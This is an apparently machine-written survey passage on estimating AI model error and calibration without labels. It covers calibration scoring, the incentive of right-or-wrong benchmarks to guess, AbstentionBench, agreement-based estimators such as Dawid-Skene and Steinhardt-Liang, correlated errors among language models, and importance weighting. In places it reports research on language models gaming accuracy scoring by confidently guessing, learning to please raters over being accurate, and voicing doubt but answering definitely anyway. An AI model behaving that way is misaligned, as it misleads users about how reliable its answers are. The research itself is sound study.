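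Niu and colleagues reported such collapses in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). A model adapted with Tent could end up giving every image the same label when it was given very small batches, a mixture of image corruptions or an uneven mix of classes. Training on unlabelled data is safer if the objective is an independent estimate of the risk, which the model cannot improve just by becoming more certain.

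With labelled data, a developer can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Draw a threshold p at random between 0 and 1, and let the model answer whenever its stated confidence c is above p. A right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. Averaged over all thresholds, the expected score is

qc − c²/2,

which is highest when c equals q. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.245 and claiming certainty earns only 0.2. Maximising this score is equivalent to minimising the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

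*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained language models in this way. On a set of hard mathematics problems, these models were right more often when they stated higher confidence. In most of the leading models tested for comparison, accuracy hardly varied with stated confidence, and the paper names OpenAI's models as the only exception.

### Right-or-wrong tests for language models

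Developers of language models usually report accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why language models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. They compare the models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

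The paper's explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the paper's bound implies that a pretrained model will give false answers for at least about 20% of birthday facts, provided it satisfies a weak form of calibration. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but this would lower its accuracy score whenever a guess would have been right.

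Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and software repair. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

Graders that miss errors make guessing even more attractive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about incentives and adds that language models used as graders often miss subtle factual errors. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten and the penalty is 3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds 72%, instead of 75%. With no penalty, even an answer that is certainly wrong scores 0.1 points on average.

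This account does not explain every falsehood, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) compares it with two other explanations. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer responses that agree with them, so a model can learn to please them rather than be accurate. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid all falsehoods by saying "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since "I don't know" also fails to match the truth when the question has an answer.

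It is also unclear how strongly benchmarks shape models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for a general audience, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument also depends on developers choosing training data and methods that raise benchmark scores.

### AbstentionBench

One test of that step is whether training for right answers makes models abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or too vague. They made some of the mathematics and science questions by removing necessary information from existing problems. The datasets also contain answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too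 often.

A test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, measured how often each abstained when it should. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average.

Training for reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. On questions that called for abstention, they abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models their developers had started from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of the reasoning training. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention and sometimes worsened it. The results for o1 were mixed.

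The most direct evidence about incentives comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Imitating example answers and learning from human preferences increased abstention in most scenarios, though not when the context lacked necessary information. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. Kalai and colleagues would predict this result, but it comes from a single family of models, and Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that the reward caused the drop.

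The measurements depend on a small language model that judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and recognised 83% of the abstentions they had identified. A model that abstained on every unanswerable question might therefore score only about 83%. Missed abstentions do not explain scores near zero, and they cannot easily explain the fall after reasoning training unless the judge was much worse at recognising abstentions by reasoning models.

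At least some of the failures seem to come from how the models turn doubt into a response, and different incentives could improve that. This would be a less severe problem than the fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty that Kirichenko and colleagues infer. They found that the reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway, and that instructions describing when to abstain increased abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

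### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers in the main benchmarks and telling the model the penalty. Each question would come with a confidence target p and an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above p. A wrong answer would lose p/(1 − p) points, so following the instruction would maximise the expected score. The paper pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the best threshold would be about 67%.

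Examiners have long penalised wrong answers in school and university entrance tests. Unlike most earlier work on language models, the proposal includes the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of models depends on its size, because a high penalty favours models that abstain more and a low one favours models that answer more. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust its answers to it and do well at every level.

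Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed this into what they call open rubrics. They point out that partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. With 75% credit for "I don't know", answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

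The paper's comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, shows how much the scoring can matter. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. If each wrong answer scored −1, o4-mini would score below −0.5 per question, worse than a model that always abstained. The paper reports that GPT-5-mini also became the more accurate of the two when the questions included the scoring rule.

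It also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, gave the first answer if it judged the two consistent, and otherwise abstained. On the usual version of SimpleQA, this reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy. The method could not raise accuracy above that of the first answers, because it never replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

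With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, withholding a set of answers improves the score if the fraction that would have been right is less than L/(1 + L). A method can therefore lower ordinary accuracy but raise the penalised score, and the paper argues that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. The paper used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so its results are not a ranking of the four models.

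Open rubrics don't settle when a model should abstain on ordinary questions, because people rarely state a penalty for errors and the right penalty varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A model may follow stated penalties perfectly in a test and still choose a poor threshold when a user states none.

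Training a model to follow a stated target has also proved difficult. Wu and colleagues gave a model questions with different targets and rewarded it using the penalty that matched each target, but the targets hardly affected its rate of wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method instead. The method takes a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, this gives +1 to the right ones and −1 to the wrong ones, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the result only when a group contains right answers, wrong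 answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

To fix this, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This restored the penalty's effect, but the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few high-target questions can dominate training. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, multiplying every reward at a given target by the same positive number, which leaves the best decision unchanged.

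For a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% of questions across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier methods barely changed as the target rose.

But 81% is still below the 90% target. A model that knew its true chance of being right and followed the rule would exceed the target, because it would answer only when that chance was above 90%. This model must therefore have overestimated its chances or failed to act on them. A 90% target corresponds to a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. On a single test with the same average figures, the model would score about −0.46 points per question under that penalty, while refusing every question would score 0.

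## Estimating error from agreement between independent predictors

A model's confidence can be wrong in ways that the unlabelled inputs don't reveal. Agreement with other predictors provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose two doctors, both better than guessing, examine the same patients separately and nearly always reach the same diagnosis. Either both are nearly always right, or they tend to make the same mistakes. If we can rule out shared mistakes, we can estimate the doctors' accuracy from how often they agree.

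The usual way to rule them out is to assume that the predictors are conditionally independent given the label. Among patients who have the disease, one doctor must be no more likely to make a mistake when the other does, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it. The doctors will still agree often, because both diagnoses depend on whether the patient has the disease.

Steinhardt and Liang credit Dawid and Skene with formalising this idea in 1979. In Dawid and Skene's model, each observer has a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label. Their algorithm, expectation-maximisation, fits these tables using only the answers. It guesses the labels, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. Platanios extended the approach in 2015, as did Jaffe and colleagues, who worked from averages of products of the answers,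 which avoids the risk that repeated guessing will settle on a poor solution.

### Three predictors and no labels

Suppose three predictors answer yes-or-no questions, the two labels are equally common, and each predictor is as likely to err on one label as on the other. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the product of two predictors' answers to the same question is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree.

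If predictor i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Under conditional independence, the mean product for predictors i and j is aᵢaⱼ. Suppose the mean products are 0.48 for the first and second predictors, 0.36 for the first and third, and 0.27 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third cancels a₂ and a₃:

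a₁² = (0.48 × 0.36) / 0.27 = 0.64.

So a₁ is 0.8, and the first predictor is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 72.5% of the time. Two predictors would not have been enough, because a single mean product of 0.48 fits many pairs of accuracies.

Suppose the first predictor is the deployed model and the other two are used only to check it. We can then use the three predictors' accuracies to calculate the chance that the model is wrong for each pattern of agreement among them.

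| Which others agree with the model | Share of inputs | Chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 52.75% | 1.0% |
| Only the second | 21.25% | 6.8% |
| Only the third | 15.25% | 14.4% |
| Neither | 10.75% | 54.0% |

In the last row, the model is right and both others are wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.275 = 4.95% of inputs. The model is wrong and both others are right on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.725 = 5.8%. These two cases make up 10.75% of inputs, and the model is wrong on 54% of those.

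If the model abstains whenever both others disagree with it, its coverage is 89.25% and its error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. Neither choosing this rule nor calculating its effect requires labels. Overruling the model in these cases, by taking a majority vote of the three, would lower the error rate from 10% to just 9.15%, because the other two are right only slightly more often than not when they both contradict it.

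The same mean products also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 27.5%, because reversing the sign of every aᵢ leaves the products unchanged. This is the reversed-label ambiguity from the yes-or-no example. Ruling it out requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that the first predictor is more accurate than guessing.

### When the predictors share mistakes

Suppose that on 20% of inputs all three predictors now always agree, and their shared answer is right half the time. They might all have learned the same misleading pattern. Nothing changes on the other 80%. The predictors now agree more often overall, so the mean products rise to 0.584, 0.488 and 0.416, and the same calculation gives misleading results.

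| Model's error rate | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| On all inputs | 8.6% | 18.0% |
| When all three predictors agree | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| After abstaining when both others disagree | 3.0% | 14.6% |

The true error rate has nearly doubled from 10%, but the estimate has fallen. Abstaining when the predictors disagree barely helps either, because they agree on every shared mistake and the model answers whenever they agree.

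More unlabelled inputs would not expose the problem, because three independent predictors with accuracies of about 91%, 85% and 79% would produce every pattern of agreement exactly as often. This is another case where two different situations produce the same unlabelled data, and here knowing that all the predictors beat guessing does not tell them apart.

A fourth predictor would provide a check on the assumption, because there would then be six mean products and only four accuracies to fit to them. If the fourth predictor also gave the shared answers, no set of four accuracies would fit all six products in this example. The mismatch would show that the assumption is false, but not what the true error rate is.

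### Known label frequencies

Donmez and colleagues showed that even one predictor can be enough to estimate error without labels if the label frequencies are known and unequal. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and a model with the same error rate on ill and healthy patients classifies 26% of them as ill. With accuracy θ, the model would classify a share 0.2θ + 0.8(1 − θ) of patients as ill, which equals 26% only if θ is 0.9.

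When the two labels are equally common, the model answers "ill" half the time whatever its accuracy, so the answers contain no information about its accuracy. Estimates are also poor when the labels are almost equally common. If 45% of patients are ill, an error of one percentage point in the share of "ill" answers shifts the estimated accuracy by ten points.

The method also fails badly if the model errs more often on one label than the other. The medical test in the first section is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. In a hospital where 60% of patients are ill, 66% of tests are positive, and the equation above gives an accuracy of 130%.

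Donmez and colleagues' solution is to compare two populations with different label frequencies. Suppose a second hospital has only 20% ill patients and 42% positive tests. If s is the share of ill patients who test positive and r is the share of healthy ones, then

0.6s + 0.4r = 0.66 and 0.2s + 0.8r = 0.42.

The only solution is s = 0.9 and r = 0.3, so the error rate is 18% in the first hospital and 26% in the second. This calculation requires the test to work the same way in both hospitals on ill patients and on healthy patients.

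With several predictors, Donmez and colleagues estimate all the error rates jointly by finding the rates that make the observed answers most likely under conditional independence. In simulations with ten predictors, the joint estimates were about as accurate as estimates from the same number of labelled examples. The fitted rates also give the probability of each label for a single input. This probability is the label's frequency multiplied by each predictor's chance of giving its answer if that label were true, scaled so that the probabilities of all the labels sum to one. The table of agreement patterns above uses this calculation to turn accuracies into pointwise errors.

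Joint estimation did worse than separate estimation on real product reviews. Donmez and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 reviews from one category, such as books, and estimated their error rates on other categories, using the knowledge that 75% of reviews were positive. The training error differed from the true error rate by 22 to 30 percentage points. Separate estimates for each classifier were off by 4 to 8 points, and joint estimates were off by 8 to 10. They attribute this to the failure of conditional independence. Joint estimation treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it is more vulnerable to shared mistakes than separate estimation, which doesn't compare the classifiers.

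They also describe a model with extra terms for pairs of predictors that tend to err together. Each extra term is another unknown to estimate from the same unlabelled answers, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

### Steinhardt and Liang's estimator

Steinhardt and Liang apply the agreement principle within a single model. They assume that the input has three parts, or views, that are conditionally independent given the label. In medicine, the views might be a scan, a blood test and a written history. For each label, the model computes a separate score from each view and adds the three scores. The separate scores act as the three predictors.

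Unlike Dawid and Skene, they can estimate losses that depend on the scores themselves, as well as right-or-wrong error. Their main example is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label. It heavily penalises confident mistakes, and developers commonly train classifiers to minimise it. The method requires a loss of the form

L(x, y) = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y),

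where fᵥ is the score from view v. For the log loss, A(x) is the term that makes the model's probabilities sum to one. It doesn't involve the true label, so its average comes straight from unlabelled inputs. What remains is to find the average score that each view gives to the true label.

These averages are in what Steinhardt and Liang call the conditional risk matrices. There is one matrix for each view, with entries

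(Mᵥ)ᵢⱼ = E[fᵥ(Xᵥ, i) | Y = j].

This is the average score that view v gives to label i when the true label is j. If each view simply votes for one label, the matrix is a table of how often it answers i when the truth is j. With πⱼ for the frequency of label j, the risk is

R = E[A(X)] − Σⱼ πⱼ [(M₁)ⱼⱼ + (M₂)ⱼⱼ + (M₃)ⱼⱼ].

To find the matrices without labels, the method uses moment equations, which relate averages of the observed scores to the unknown entries. Write hᵥ(i) for the score that view v gives to label i on a random input. Then

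E[h₁(i)] = Σⱼ πⱼ (M₁)ᵢⱼ,

E[h₁(i) h₂(l)] = Σⱼ πⱼ (M₁)ᵢⱼ (M₂)ₗⱼ,

E[h₁(i) h₂(l) h₃(m)] = Σⱼ πⱼ (M₁)ᵢⱼ (M₂)ₗⱼ (M₃)ₘⱼ,

and similarly for the other views and pairs. The left sides are averages over unlabelled inputs. On the right, conditional independence allows the average of a product, for a given label, to be written as a product of averages. The mean products in the three-predictor example are a special case of the second equation.

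That example needed only pairs because it assumed equal label frequencies and symmetric errors. Without those assumptions, three yes-or-no predictors have seven unknowns, namely two error rates each and the frequency of one label. Their answers can form eight patterns whose shares sum to one, so the data provide seven independent figures. Two predictors have five unknowns but provide only three figures. Steinhardt and Liang note that the risk cannot in general be identified from two views, although it may be possible to find an upper bound. More than three views can be merged into three groups.

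With k labels, the third equation gives a k × k × k array, called a tensor. Tensor decomposition splits it into k simpler arrays, one for each label, each the product of one column from each of the three matrices. Only one such split exists if no column in any of the matrices is a linear combination of that matrix's other columns, whereas a two-way table can usually be split in many ways. The equations involve only averages, so Steinhardt and Liang make no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

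### Naming the labels and counting the inputs

The decomposition separates the k classes but doesn't identify which label belongs to each. For digits, it would find ten groups of images and the average scores for each, but not which group is the sevens. The algorithm assigns the labels in the way that gives the lowest risk, which Steinhardt and Liang call the optimistic risk. Ten groups can be labeled in about 3.6 million ways, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all.

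The optimistic risk equals the true risk if, for inputs of each class, the correct label has the lowest average loss. If a model confuses two classes so badly that this condition fails, the estimate can be too low but never too high. This is a weakness in a safety check, because the estimate can be reassuring when the model is most seriously wrong.

Steinhardt and Liang's main theorem concerns how many unlabelled inputs the method needs. To estimate the matrices and label frequencies to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

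m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ) / ε²

inputs, where "poly" stands for some polynomial. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many inputs. The number also grows when the rarest label, with frequency π_min, becomes rarer, and when the scores are larger, as measured by their average total square τ. Steinhardt and Liang report that the dependence on the number of labels is roughly cubic in practice.

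The quantity λ measures how well the views distinguish the labels, and it is zero if some view cannot distinguish them all. This matters in the three-predictor example because we divide by the mean product of the second and third predictors. If each were right only 55% of the time, that mean would be 0.01. Chance typically moves a mean product by about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000 inputs, so the measured value could easily be zero.

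The bound doesn't depend on the input size or the number of model parameters. Unlike reweighting under covariate shift, the method also doesn't require the target data to resemble the source data. A hospital could use the method on data from a new kind of scanner, as long as the three views remained conditionally independent.

That condition is hard to meet in practice. There may be several ways to write the digit 4, for example, and a writer's style affects every part of the image. Steinhardt and Liang's method can handle this if the views are independent given a finer category, such as each style of 4. The scores must then carry enough information to tell the finer categories apart. Yes-or-no answers do not, so this extension would not help with the three predictors that share mistakes. Another extension covers sequences, such as the words of a sentence, and uses the sequence's past, present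 and future as the three views.

### Training on the estimated risk

The estimate can also serve as a training objective. Minimising entropy, as Tent does, can reward a model for becoming more certain of its mistakes. For logistic regression, a classifier that computes its scores as weighted sums of features, Steinhardt and Liang write the log loss as

R(θ) = E[A(θ; X)] − θ · φ̄,

where θ is the list of weights and φ̄ is the average of the features that go with the true labels. They estimate φ̄ once, from the moment equations, and then choose the weights that minimise R. Simply making the weights larger doesn't help a model that is often wrong, because A then grows faster than the second term.

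If the estimate of φ̄ is off by at most ε and the weights have length at most ρ, the trained model's risk is at most 2ερ above the lowest risk possible with such weights. Training usually takes about d times as many unlabelled inputs as estimating the risk of one fixed model, where d is the number of weights. It also needs a seed model, a rough classifier good enough to name the labels correctly.

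Steinhardt and Liang tested both uses on a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They built each image from three images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so the three views were conditionally independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and then dimmed the pixels of 10,000 test images by increasing amounts, depending on each pixel's distance from the centre.

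The estimator followed the true risk closely over the full range of distortion. The baselines for comparison were the error on held-out source images, which is valid only if the source and target match, and the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is valid only if those predictions are calibrated. When used for training, the method did worse than keeping the seed model if the distortion was small, but it did much better as the distortion grew and stayed close to a model trained with labels from the distorted images. With a seed model trained on only 300 labelled images, the results were generally good but more variable, and the decomposition sometimes started from a bad solution.

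These experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but not how often real data satisfy it. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether the risk can still be estimated when the views are somewhat dependent.

### From an average to single inputs

A hospital could use this estimate to decide whether to keep a model in service, but not to decide which scans to send to a doctor. The pointwise error of one input depends on how likely its particular scores are under each label. The method finds only the average scores for each label, and many different distributions have the same averages. One could reduce each view's score to a vote for one label and apply the formula of Donmez and colleagues, but this would discard how strongly each view favours its answer.

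One should estimate the accuracies on all inputs and then calculate the selective risk from them, as in the first table, rather than run the estimator on the answered inputs alone. An abstention rule that uses all the predictors makes them dependent among the inputs it keeps. In the original three-predictor example, the mistakes are independent across all inputs, but the rule removes every input on which both other predictors contradict the model. On the answered inputs, the mean products are about 0.658, 0.524 and 0.182, and the calculation gives the model an accuracy of 119%.

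### Scores that follow bell curves

Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, make an assumption about the shape of the score distribution instead of assuming independent views. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of many features, such as the frequencies of thousands of words. Sums of many small terms tend to follow a bell curve, even when the terms are somewhat dependent. If this holds within each of two classes, the scores of all unlabelled inputs follow a mixture of two bell curves.

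The method finds the centres and widths of the curves that best fit the observed scores, then uses these curves to calculate the expected loss. It assumes that the label frequencies are known and unequal, though it's enough to know which label is more common, since that determines which curve belongs to which class.

They also let a model abstain on single inputs. Suppose 70% of patients are healthy, with scores centred on −1, and 30% are ill, with scores centred on +1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A model that answers "ill" for every positive score has an error rate of about 16%. At a score of 2, its chance of being wrong is only 4%. At a score of 0.2 it is 61%, because healthy patients are common enough to outnumber ill ones at that score.

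Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on messages from internet newsgroups. They trained six classifiers, each to tell two broad topics apart, such as science and computing, and applied each to messages from different subtopics. The true log losses ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, and the estimates were off by 0.005 to 0.024, or 1% to 4.4%. According to the paper's text, the absolute errors were below 0.02 and the relative accuracy was above 96%, but in its table the classifier for talk and science meets neither threshold. These results are for log loss, so they don't show how well the method would estimate an error rate.

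Comparing the observed scores with the fitted mixture partly tests the bell-curve assumption. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the assumption held well for text, digits and faces, except possibly when a classifier relied on only a few features. But a good fit doesn't prove that each curve contains only one class. If some ill patients have scores typical of healthy patients, the two fitted curves could match the scores well and still give the wrong error rate.

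### Two answers from one language model

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its answers can be checked against each other. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* uses this to calibrate confidence without labels. During calibration, the model answers each question twice, and the method records only whether the two final answers agree. The method aims to predict an answer's self-consistency, the chance that a fresh response would agree with it.

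A single comparison gives little information about one question, but comparisons from many questions can be pooled. Suppose the model's existing confidence score is about 0.9 on 100 questions, and the two answers agree on 70 of them. The average self-consistency of those answers is then about 70%, so the method changes the score from 0.9 to 0.7. It adjusts all scores at once by fitting a step function that never falls as the score rises. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. A second version first trains a new score to predict agreement from the model's internal state.

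Dawid and Skene assume that predictors are independent given the correct answer. Two separate samples from one model are easy to make independent given the question, but they are not independent given the correct answer, because the same misconceptions affect both. The method does not correct for this, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a self-consistency of 100%.

The paper's guarantee therefore covers only self-consistency. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of questions used to fit the step function, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many questions. How well the confidence matches accuracy depends on how closely self-consistency tracks correctness, which can't be measured from the unlabelled questions.

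The tests covered nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.7 percentage points when confidence came from token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of its response. Recalibrating these probabilities reduced the gap to 6.9 points. The newly trained score had a gap of 8.3 points, and a version trained with correct answers had a gap of 5.1 points.

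Self-consistency was a better guide in mathematics than elsewhere. Even when the researchers measured it directly, using 100 extra responses per question, the gap was 3.7 points in mathematics and 14.4 on other questions. Extra responses can't close that gap because they show what the model tends to say rather than what is true.

Recalibrating the token probabilities preserves their order apart from ties, so it doesn't help to choose which answers to withhold. Token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65.5% of the time on average. The new score, trained on five responses per question, reached 70.8%, and a version trained with labels reached 73.2%. Measuring self-consistency with 100 responses to each test question reached 83.6% but took far more computation.

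When the new score was used to decide which answers to withhold, average confidence stayed fairly close to accuracy among both the answered and the withheld questions, so a user could estimate the selective risk as well as reduce it. The guarantee does not apply when the new questions come from a different source. In tests with other languages or datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 11 points for the newly trained score and 13.4 points for recalibrated token probabilities. In transfers between mathematics datasets, the recalibrated probabilities did worse than the original ones.

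### Shared errors between language models

Using a different model for the second opinion should help if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

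Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Agreement may therefore become a worse guide to error as models become more accurate. One possible reason is that better models no longer make easily avoided mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong have a wrong answer that all of them are likely to choose. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

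*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on wrong answers. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one to trust without labels.

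These figures concern which wrong answer the models choose. Agreement also misleads when models fail on the same questions, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models used to grade text. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

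k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total above 2.6.

This correlation would make the three-predictor method underestimate the error rate. Suppose three yes-or-no predictors are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The mean product for each pair would be 0.36 if the errors were independent, but the correlation raises it to about 0.61. The method then estimates that each predictor is right 89% of the time, which gives an error rate of 11% instead of 20%.

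*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared misconception, because even perfect forecasters err together when an event is surprising. If two forecasters correctly give every event a 50% chance, their errors are perfectly correlated. The lower correlation among humans suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain the 0.77, but that figure doesn't measure shared misconceptions alone.

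Choosing more varied models reduces the correlation between their errors but leaves much of it in place. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

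Shared errors also distort the common practice of using one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues treated a strong model's answers as correct and scored other models against them. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The method also understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge, which got no credit for correct answers where the judge was wrong. They advise using questions with known answers to correct the error rates for each pair of model and judge.

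## Carrying error estimates from labelled data to unlabelled data

Comparing predictors with one another requires no labels, but most deployed models also come with labelled source data, which can be used to measure an error rate. That error rate applies to the target data only if the two populations match. When they differ, the source labels can still help if something about the model's errors stays the same. The methods below make different assumptions about what that is.

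### Reweighting the source errors

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, so a fixed model's pointwise error e(x) stays the same. We can then estimate the target risk by giving each labelled source input a weight, which is how common that input is in the target population relative to the source:

R_target(f) = E_source[w(X) · 1[f(X) ≠ Y]], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This procedure is called importance weighting.

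Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of easy scans and 30% of hard ones. At the hospital that built it, 80% of scans are easy, so the model's error rate there is 10%. At a second hospital, only 40% are easy. Easy scans are half as common there, so they get a weight of 0.5, and hard scans are three times as common, so they get a weight of 3. A sample of 1,000 labelled scans from the first hospital contains about 40 errors on easy scans and 60 on hard ones. Weighted, these count as 20 and 180 errors, or 200 per 1,000 scans, which gives an error rate of 20% at the second hospital.

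The estimate now depends mostly on the 200 hard scans in the sample. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of labels is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,000²/2,000 = 500. The 1,000 source labels therefore give about as precise an estimate as 500 labels from the second hospital would. An exact calculation, which accounts for errors being more variable on hard scans, gives about 410. If only 1% of the source scans had been hard, the rule would give 28. If none had been, no weighting could correct for their absence, which is why Garg and colleagues require every kind of target input to also occur in the source.

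With real images, nobody can measure how common each input is. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions computing the weights instead from a few slices of the data that capture the changes relevant to the model's loss. In their tests of the method, Garg and colleagues computed the weights from the classifier's confidence alone. This is much easier, but it assumes that the error rate at each confidence level stays the same.

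*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* is mainly about cases where a population and the quality of its data change together. Suppose the second hospital records body weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A patient recorded at 150 is no longer unusually heavy, so the probability of disease given the recorded input has changed. Importance weighting would only give more weight to the heaviest patients in the source.

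Whether an abstention threshold has to change under covariate shift depends on how the user chose it. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the best rule is to abstain when e(x) exceeds 0.2. This rule is still best at the second hospital, because e(x) is the same there. A threshold chosen to reach a certain coverage or selective risk has to change.

| What the user fixes | First hospital | Second hospital |
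|---|---|---|
| Abstention costs 0.2 | Answers easy scans: coverage 80%, selective risk 5% | Answers easy scans: coverage 40%, selective risk 5% |
| Coverage of 80% | Answers easy scans: selective risk 5% | Answers easy scans and two-thirds of hard ones: selective risk 17.5% |
| Selective risk of at most 10% | Answers everything | Answers easy scans and one-sixth of hard ones: coverage 50% |

A hospital that wanted a selective risk of 10% but kept the old rule of answering every input would have a selective risk of 20%. It can find the new threshold without new labels, because the weights that correct the overall error rate also correct the error rate among the answered inputs.

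### Averaging confidence on the target data

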